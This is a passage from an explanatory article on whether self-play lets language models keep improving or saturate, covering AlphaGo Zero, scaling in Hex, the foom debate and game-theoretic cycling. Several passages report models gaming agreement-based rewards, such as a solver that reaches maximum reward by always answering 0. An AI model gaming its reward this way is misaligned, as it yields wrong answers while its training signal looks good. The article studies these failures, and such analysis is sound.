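# Self-play in language models: sustained gains or saturation

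## What self-play is and how lasting improvement is told from saturation

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which its opponents, or the problems it works on, come from the system itself or its copies. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used self-play in the 1950s, and DeepMind made it famous in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots, whose early training depends on human writing. A model that could set its own exercises would need less of that writing and might keep improving for as long as it had computing power. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write that such a system's learning is unbounded in principle, but that existing methods for language models plateau in long runs. Judging whether an experiment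 shows lasting improvement or a plateau requires knowing what counts as self-play and what a plateau looks like in the data.

### Two forms of self-play

Most self-play uses reinforcement learning, in which the system makes an attempt, a reward (a single number) scores it, and the training program adjusts the system's parameters to make attempts like the well-scored ones more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats the language-model version as a one-move game in which the model receives a question, writes an answer and earns a reward, and training raises the average reward. The procedure doesn't specify where the questions or opponents come from, and self-play is one way to supply them.

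In symmetric self-play, copies of one agent compete in the same role. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one network plays both noughts and crosses. It moves almost at random at first, and crosses sometimes wins because noughts failed to block a line. The update makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Both players are the same network, so the opponent improves as fast as the player. In later games, noughts blocks more often, and crosses has to build two threats at once to win. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play in games as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to a language model, which played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. A prompt assigned the side, and the model received a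 reward only at the end of the game, of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Asymmetric self-play has a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which answers them. Often one model fills both roles under different prompts. In an early step of Chen and colleagues' arithmetic run, the proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189. Suppose the solver tries this eight times and gets 621 six times, 611 once and 631 once. There is no answer key, so the method treats the majority answer, 621, as correct. The six attempts that gave it get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The proposer gets 1 because some but not all of the attempts agreed. It would get 0 if all eight agreed (too easy) or all eight differed (too hard). Ten steps into the run, the proposer was writing 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7.

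The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is right. Here it is a majority vote, but it can also be a program that runs code or checks a proof. Among the best-known systems of this kind, Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, and R-Zero uses a majority vote.

### Near relatives that are not self-play

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of game-style search methods used outside games, found that the meaning of "self-play" varies from paper to paper, perhaps because the term has no standard definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines it as training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents, a definition that excludes several well-known methods.

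One method trains a model on its own filtered answers. In STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a model writes out reasoning for a given set of problems, the training program keeps the solutions that reach the known answer, and the model trains on those before repeating the process. The answer key does the verifying and the problem set never changes, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies this as self-play because the model acts as both generator and verifier. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), such methods saturate once they have exhausted the distribution they started from. Such a plateau is weak evidence about whether a loop that writes new problems would also saturate.

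Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of checkable problems is easy to mistake for self-play because it uses the same update and often the same verifiers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gained much of its skill this way. But Liu and colleagues point out that the approach depends on problems and answers that people curate. Its successes show that rewards can teach reasoning, but not whether a model can supply the problems itself.

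AI systems that do AI research are even further from self-play. They propose hypotheses, run experiments and find algorithms, and Chen, Wang and Qu put them in a separate category because the improvement compounds across systems, not within one. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found faster matrix-multiplication routines that Google then used in its own AI infrastructure. Evidence for this kind of improvement is not evidence for improvement through self-play, or vice versa. A laboratory could speed up a great deal this way without using self-play in training, and a self-play run could make a model ever better at proving theorems without that model contributing anything to AI research.

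### The shapes a curve can take

The terms for success and failure in self-play all refer to a graph of test scores against training. Training is measured in rounds or, better, in compute. The test is a fixed set of problems or opponents, chosen beforehand, that the system did not write and does not grade or train on.

Training saturates, or plateaus, when the gain from each further stretch shrinks towards zero. In a proposer–solver run from *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model's ability to predict the output of Python programs improved quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stagnated. Training collapses when performance falls below a level it had already reached, often below that of the starting model.

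When self-play cycles, the curve stays flat or wavers even though each new version beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn, by training against itself, to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game but only breaks even against a fixed opponent who chooses at random. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where the proposer cycles between kinds of questions from one round to the next.

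A gain is sustained if performance keeps rising by at least some fixed amount per unit of training, and accelerating if the rises get larger. Both definitions assume a linear horizontal axis. Researchers often plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right means ten times as much compute. A straight line on that axis looks like steady progress, although each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

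### Scores that cannot serve as the test

A model's win rate against its own past version can rise even if it is only cycling through strategies, as the rock-paper-scissors program shows. A flat win rate is no more informative. In *PyTAG*, Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) trained agents by self-play on a set of tabletop games. In most of the games, the win rate during training stayed near 50 per cent because the opponents improved too. In tic-tac-toe it dropped almost to zero, because good players draw. Only games against an outside opponent, a standard tree-search program, revealed whether the agents had improved. The tic-tac-toe agent ended up drawing about 90 per cent of its games against this program. In the card game Exploding Kittens, the training win rate was also near 50 per cent, but the agent won about 30 per cent of its games against the program throughout training, with no visible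 improvement.

Ratings help only in part. An Elo rating is calculated from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Leela Zero, a public Go project, rated each new network only against the previous best. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that this method is known to inflate ratings, although tests against fixed opponents confirmed that Leela Zero was getting stronger. For its own experiments on a small board, the SAI project used a panel of 15 older networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) included established programs, such as the chess engine Stockfish, in AlphaZero's rating tournament and anchored the scale to their published ratings.

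Results against even a varied pool of past selves can mislead, because a player may improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. *ShuttleArena* (2026) makes this point about simulated badminton. Each of its comparisons uses 200 rallies, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

A rising reward on self-made problems has the same weakness, because the proposer may have begun to write easier problems. A good proposer keeps the solver near the edge of its ability, so the success rate can also stay flat while the solver improves. When the reward is based on agreement among the model's own answers, it can lose all connection to whether they are correct. Pu and colleagues let a solver make 16 attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt by the share of the 16 that agreed with it. In runs that didn't filter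 the problems, the reward neared its maximum within about 200 steps while true accuracy fell to almost nothing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this failure in a small model that answered one question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Both times, the model reached the right result in its working but gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the maximum reward.

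### Held-out tests and pass@k

A held-out test consists of problems that were not used in training. Chen and colleagues generated 4,096 multiplication problems for such a test, and self-play raised accuracy from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent. A control that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 82.6 per cent on average, so a little of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained their model on games and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, where its average rose from 34.0 to 44.5.

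However, averages can hide a failure. In one of Pu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the task being trained had dropped to 0.4 per cent, while an average that included easier and less related tasks was 32.9, slightly above its starting value.

Many papers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, this chance is 10 per cent for one attempt and 57 per cent for eight. The choice of k can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at any k, whereas one that solves every problem with probability 0.3 scores 30 per cent at k = 1 and 94 per cent at k = 8. Scores from two rounds can therefore be compared to measure a gain only if k is the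 same in both.

Bailey and colleagues report pass@8, but their main measure is the share of about 3,300 theorems that the system has proved at any point in the run. A proof checker confirms each proof, so the count is sound. The system trains on those same theorems, so the share is not a held-out score. It also cannot fall, so a collapse would show up only as a flat line.

### Why three rounds settle so little

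Suppose the first round of self-play gains 4 points on a fixed outside test, and each later round gains q times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is 4 + 4q + ... + 4qⁿ⁻¹, which equals 4(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) when q is not 1. If q is below 1, the total never exceeds 4/(1 − q), which is 8 points when q = 0.5. If q is 1, every round gains 4 points, and if q is above 1, each round gains more than the last.

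| q | Gains in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 4, 3.2, 2.6 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | 10.8 | 26.1 | 40 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 12.0 | 40.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 4, 4.4, 4.8 | 13.2 | 63.7 | none |

The cases' scores differ widely after ten rounds, but after three, a saturating run with q = 0.9 and an accelerating one with q = 1.1 differ by only 2.4 points, which is less than the noise in many tests. On a 500-problem test with a score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 4 points either way. On a 100-question test, the size of the algebra test that Chen and colleagues used, it is nearly 10. Using the same problems each round cancels some of this error, and a careful test could probably distinguish q = 0.5 from q = 1. But repeated training runs also vary, with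 a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points in Chen and colleagues' algebra and coding experiments.

The value of q can also change between rounds. Gains of 4, 2 and 1.3 points look much like the first row of the table, but if they continue as 4 divided by the round number, the total passes 20 points after a hundred rounds and has no upper limit. A model may also reach the test's maximum score while it is still improving. If it starts at 40 per cent and gains 4 points a round, it reaches 100 per cent in round fifteen.

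Published runs have stopped improving at about this point. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) retrained two models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third iteration one had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6, but further iterations brought little gain or lowered the scores. R-Zero declined more sharply in *Questioning the Questions*, where Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline for their own method. By round three it had raised a small model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.17 to 49.10, but by round ten the average was 34.60, more than 11 points below the untrained model. Their five-round comparison follows earlier papers in listing each method's best checkpoint, so it reports 49.10 for R-Zero and does not show the decline.

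Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, held up much better. Its best score in the first five rounds was 5.47 points above the starting model's, and at round ten its score was 5.75 points above. They call these gains sustained, meaning that the model kept them. By the definitions used here, the curve is a plateau, because the last five rounds raised the best score by about 0.3 points and more than half of the final gain came in round one.

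## The forecast that self-play will speed up AI progress

The forecast rests on the hope that a model could keep improving without new human data if it set its own exercises. When one model both sets and solves the problems, each round starts with a model that is better at both, so the supply of suitable problems should keep up with its ability. The boldest version adds that a stronger model also learns faster, so progress speeds up.

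### Four premises

The forecast depends on four claims:

1. Supply: self-made problems never run out. In every round the model can produce problems that are new to it and just hard enough to teach it something.
2. Checking: a verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones without human help, even on problems that no person has solved.
3. Transfer: skill on self-made problems carries over to problems that people care about.
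4. Returns: the gain from each further round does not fall too fast.

Sustained gains require all of these conditions. Without a supply of new problems, the solver has nothing left to learn. Without sound checking, training rewards mistakes, as happened in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs. Without transfer, the model improves only at its own puzzles. Even with endless, well-checked and relevant problems, each round might add too little to justify paying for the next. In the table of gains above, q has to stay at 1 or higher.

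Progress accelerates only if q is above 1, which could happen in two ways. A stronger model might write more instructive problems or learn more from each attempt, which would speed up self-play itself. Or its new skill might extend to AI research, so that it designs better training methods. The second route requires much more transfer, because skill at self-made exercises would have to carry over to improving AI. Checking must also stay fast, because if harder problems take far longer to verify, the delay can cancel out the faster learning.

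### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The forecast owes much of its appeal to two DeepMind programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how one of them, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself. A neural network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produce better move probabilities. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and predict the winner, and the search in the next game uses the improved network.

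The search keeps this process going by giving the network a stronger player to imitate. In the final tournament, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the network with search reached 5,185. Language models have no equally effective search. At every step, a language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments, compared with at most 362 moves in Go. In 2026, the robotics researcher Eric Jang discussed rebuilding AlphaGo on the Dwarkesh Podcast, with one chapter on why this search doesn't work for language models.

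DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch, with a larger network the second time. Its successor AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games.

| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | Passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days |
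| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Passed Elmo in under 2 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | Passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours |

AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. Elmo was the reigning computer champion in shogi, or Japanese chess. AlphaZero's short training times reflect the large amount of hardware it used. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games.

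The ratings rose steeply and then flattened. The best human player had a rating of about 3,700 at the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), and AlphaGo Zero passed 4,000 in three days. In the longer, 40-day training run, it overtook AlphaGo Master on day 21, as Discover magazine reported. Master's rating was 4,858, so AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to about that level in the first 21 days and gained roughly 330 points in the remaining 19. The estimate is rough because the final tournament allowed more thinking time than the tests during training. With a gap of that size, the stronger player is expected to win 87 per cent of games, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 out of 100.

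Chess shows a similar slowdown. AlphaZero matched Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. At the end of training, it won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. That is a score of 64 per cent, or a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Part of the slowdown may come from the measure, since strong players often draw, which compresses the rating differences between them.

Gains from self-play can level off while a program still has room to improve. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the search during play still made its final model about 200 Elo points stronger. Such a large gain would be unlikely if the model already played almost perfectly. The paper concluded that the size of the network was limiting the program.

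These results support the four premises very unevenly. Supply was automatic, because the opponent was always as strong as the player. Checking required only the rules of the game. Returns fell, but they became small only after the program was far beyond human level. The results did not test transfer, because the program only had to play the game it practised. DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate AlphaZero, so skill at chess never had to help with shogi.

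Silver and colleagues showed that human examples can hold a system back. They trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. But self-play accounts for only part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee, because people had also improved the network's design. When the team trained different designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added around another 600.

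DeepMind hoped to apply its techniques beyond games. Its announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), listed protein folding, reducing energy use and the search for new materials as possible applications if similar techniques worked on other structured problems. Meeting that condition involves supply, checking and transfer.

### How strength grows with compute

A single training curve isn't enough to separate the limits of the game from those of the network. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied both the game and the network. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play. He then had 2,800 saved versions of the models play one another.

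Every run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play through a steep rise to a plateau. Jones then took the best model at each level of compute across all runs. Their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws also wins two thirds of the time.

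The frontier thus rises in a straight line only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, and if compute is used at a constant rate, the gains shrink towards zero. AlphaZero already has the feedback that the forecast relies on, since a stronger player generates better training games, but this did not make the frontier curve upwards on the rating scale. Jones looked for sudden jumps that might mark a key insight and found none, though he noted that this smoothness might be specific to Hex.

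Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, with similar exponents in both. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), such regularity lets developers calculate the best network size for a given compute budget in advance.

Whether these returns count as falling depends partly on the unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In Jones's experiments, tenfold compute added 500 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18, so the odds grew faster than the compute. A forecast about language models also needs a specified unit, and neither ratings nor odds in a board game translate directly into scientific or economic value.

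Hex also has a ceiling that mathematics and programming may lack. Once a model plays perfectly, more training can't improve its results. But each one-step increase in board size put perfect play about 500 points further above random play and multiplied the compute needed to reach it by seven. People who expect open-ended gains from self-play think problems that models make for themselves will work like a board that keeps growing. Even then, judging by the Hex figures, each further step would take several times as much compute as the last.

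### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued over "foom", a rise in capability so rapid that a single AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it likely, while Hanson expected slower progress, spread across an economy in which many firms contribute knowledge and specialised components.

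In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program used none of the Go knowledge that players had accumulated over centuries, and it played better without it. One laboratory had built it from a single network and a search, without a market of suppliers. He was most impressed that, in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Human researchers had made that advance by improving and simplifying the design, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

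Hanson replied that the real issue was breadth. He had never doubted that a simple tool could be superhuman at a narrow task, such as sorting lists or linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Running anything as varied as an economy, he argued, takes complicated combinations of tools, and the effort goes into managing the complexity. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had made the related point that innovation usually comes in many small steps and only rarely in big ones. He thought the best evidence would come from seeing how complex systems had to be when they were both strong and broad.

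Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagree about whether simple methods will keep replacing complicated ones as the range of tasks widens. Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. They are broad systems with a fairly simple and uniform design, which favours Yudkowsky. But they got their breadth from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, and that fits Hanson's emphasis on content better. The exchange settles less about self-play than its fame suggests, because Yudkowsky's argument from speed concerned human researchers improving a program, and Hanson in effect doubted that success in one closed game transfers to anything else.

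### Who makes the forecast now

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, is one of the most prominent advocates of learning without human examples. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating human data will not take AI far beyond human ability. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions in an environment. This includes more than self-play. An agent that runs chemistry experiments also learns from experience, but its ideas are tested in the laboratory and much of the difficulty of its problems comes from the chemistry itself. Their forecast could therefore come true even if models prove poor at inventing their own problems.

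Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment. Three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II. The investment shows that well-informed people take the idea seriously, but it doesn't measure the returns from self-play.

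*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei and colleagues, December 2025) is a more direct attempt to apply self-play. One model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them, and automated tests check whether each repair works. The paper presents this as a first step towards superintelligent software agents. The tests are a good way to check repairs, but the supply of problems still depends on software that people wrote.

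### Acceleration through AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. His opening case rests on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where computers can check answers, and on signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. It does not depend on self-play. Patel reports, for example, that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026.

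Patel's argument also assumes that results can be checked. A new training method either lowers a model's error or doesn't, just as a proof is either right or wrong. But his argument depends much less on a supply of new problems, because the laboratories already know what they want to improve. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions", and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This reply is strong for automated research on a fixed target but weaker for self-play, where the proposer's whole job is to pose good questions. Solving a problem that people posed is evidence only of a powerful solver.

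*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's complaint that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that models can't game. Patel proposes several measures, including a model's error on text held back from training and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that advances in learning methods apply well beyond the tasks they were developed on. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation, and developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. These examples support the claim that methods transfer between tasks, as AlphaZero's algorithm did across three games, but a self-play run also needs the skills learned by a single model to carry over to other tasks.

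Patel comes closest to self-play in his discussion of data. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better model designs did. The main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. Machine learning specialists made these improvements without being experts in the subjects the data covered, so Patel expects automated AI researchers to make them too. Models already produce useful training material, but in these cases someone outside the training run designs the process.

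In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects AI to improve itself without runaway acceleration. Such acceleration, he writes, assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process loses no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Agents can already lower a single error score, he writes, but a lower score doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers, he adds, make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the last stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks.

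Since Lambert wrote in March 2026, progress has been faster than his warning about narrow research might suggest. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Patel notes that the evaluator METR also found Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier. But Lambert already expected AI to handle well-scoped tasks. The linear progress he expects would also count as sustained gain, so he and Patel disagree mainly about whether progress will accelerate.

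Self-play could matter more if other resources stopped growing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes a "software-only singularity", in which compute and human data stay roughly fixed while better AI finds ever more efficient ways to use them. He gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. With human data fixed, part of the improvement would probably have to come from training material that models make for themselves. If returns resembled those in Hex, more rounds of the same method would not be enough, because training would have to become ten times as efficient every year for each year's model to gain another 500 points on the same compute budget.

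## Why self-play can go in circles

AlphaGo Zero grew stronger by playing against itself, but a rock-paper-scissors player trained the same way just cycles through the same strategies. Whether a new self-play system improves or cycles depends on the structure of its game, and game theorists had partly explained why by 1951.

### Answering the average of past play

In that year George Brown proposed a learning rule called fictitious play. In each round, a player picks the best reply to the frequencies of its opponent's past moves. In self-play, those past moves are also the player's own. Suppose the player opens with rock and repeats its last move whenever two replies are equally good. It then plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times. The player keeps cycling through the moves, but each run is only three moves longer than the one before. Each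 run is therefore a smaller fraction of all the moves played so far, and the frequencies of the three moves approach one third each. If the player instead drew its moves at random from this record, with a win worth 1 point and a loss −1, the strongest possible opponent would gain an average of 0.13 points a game after 46 rounds, but only 0.03 after 976.

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The average of past play approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The latest strategy can still keep circling forever, so the proof gives no guarantee for a training run that saves only its newest model.

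In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the average does not settle. The first player picks a row and the second picks a column, and each cell lists the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0–0 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Middle | 1–2 | 0–0 | 2–1 |
| Bottom | 2–1 | 1–2 | 0–0 |

Suppose they start at Top and Centre. The second player does better against Top by switching to Right. The first player then does better against Right by switching to Middle, and after six such switches they are back where they started. Each run of rounds without a switch is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the newest run always makes up a large share of all rounds played and the averages keep swinging. The players share 3 points in every round of the cycle but only 2 on average at the equilibrium, where they choose at random and sometimes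 land on a cell worth nothing to either. Both players therefore benefit from the cycle, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game.

### A rating plus a cycle

Most games lie somewhere between a pure test of skill and rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game are the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out.

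Take three players, A, B and C, with ratings of 0, 1 and 2. On ratings alone, B beats A by 1, C beats B by 1 and C beats A by 2. Now add a cycle of size c, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by c. B then beats A by 1 + c, C beats B by 1 + c, and A's result against C is c − 2. With c = 3, the full table is:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
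| B | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +4 | 0 | +1 |

A is the weakest player and beats the strongest. The averages still rank the three correctly, because c cancels out of every row.

Self-play that starts from A moves to B and then to C. If the cyclic advantage c is below 2, C beats both of the others and training stops at the best player. If c is above 2, A beats C, so a learner looking for anything that beats its latest version can return to A, the weakest of the three. Self-play therefore gets stuck in a cycle only if the cyclic advantage is larger than the rating gap between the weakest and strongest players.

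A single rating for each player hides this. It predicts that C will beat A by 2, but C loses by 1. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. In plain rock-paper-scissors, all three moves average zero, but if a second copy of scissors joins, rock's average becomes positive and paper's negative, although none of the original players has changed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a seemingly outclassed player may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

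Researchers tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game with strong cycles. Two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. A split of 5–5–0 beats 4–3–3, which beats 6–2–2, which beats 5–5–0. On an equal training budget, self-play did worse than three methods that train against a population of opponents. Much of that gap, at least in this game, arose because the comparison discarded self-play's earlier players and set only its final one against entire populations. When the researchers kept every player self-play had produced and assessed them as a group, self-play came out slightly ahead of two of the three methods.

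### Spinning tops

Go contains cycles too, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that one of them includes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the construction, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that names the winner, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can hold any pattern of results, including a cycle that runs through every number. Nobody trying to win would play like this, which helps explain why AlphaGo Zero did not get stuck in such cycles.

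Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that skill. The shape is narrow at the top because a nearly perfect player has few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. It is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to all the others. It is wider in the middle, where players of similar overall strength have different weaknesses, so one style can counter another.

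To test this, they assembled about 1,000 players for each of eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players were search programs with different depths and random seeds, and some aimed to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of 900 agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar training.

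"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured cycling partly by counting groups of three players that beat one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Its main method, Nash clustering, finds the equilibrium mixture of all the players in a game and puts the players in that mixture into a top cluster. It then repeats the process on the remaining players until none are left. A cluster of one means that a single player is best at that level, while a large cluster means that many players counter one another. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling strength, which produces the spinning-top shape.

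Some of that shape comes from how the players were chosen. In the board games, the lower tip came from programs that aimed to lose. In StarCraft, the early agents are at the bottom because later agents trained specifically to beat them. Human games provide better evidence for the upper part. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycling at middling ratings.

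Some games, including Blotto, do not have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as skill rises, because a strong player has to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins. Even in games with this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues' simulated learner went in circles when it trained against too few opponents. They made the simulation deliberately pessimistic by always moving the learner to the weakest player that beat its current opponents on average. A learner that starts high on the spinning top faces fewer cycles, and they list search and imitating human players among the ways to get a high start. Language models may benefit in the same way from their early training on human writing, if their tasks have this shape.

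### What the two-player zero-sum case guarantees

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. However, it may not win as much as possible. Random play in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against everyone, including a player who always picks rock, whom paper would beat every time. Because the guarantee holds against any opponent, two players that reached an equilibrium in separate training runs will not lose on average to each other or to people, even if neither has seen a human game.

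Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods can solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough compute and memory. In games that involve cooperation, however, they write that even infinite compute does not guarantee good results with people, because there may be countless conventions for working together, of which people use only a few. For example, agents that developed a language from scratch through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

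Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. Similar methods reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, but Diplomacy is a harder case.

### Diplomacy

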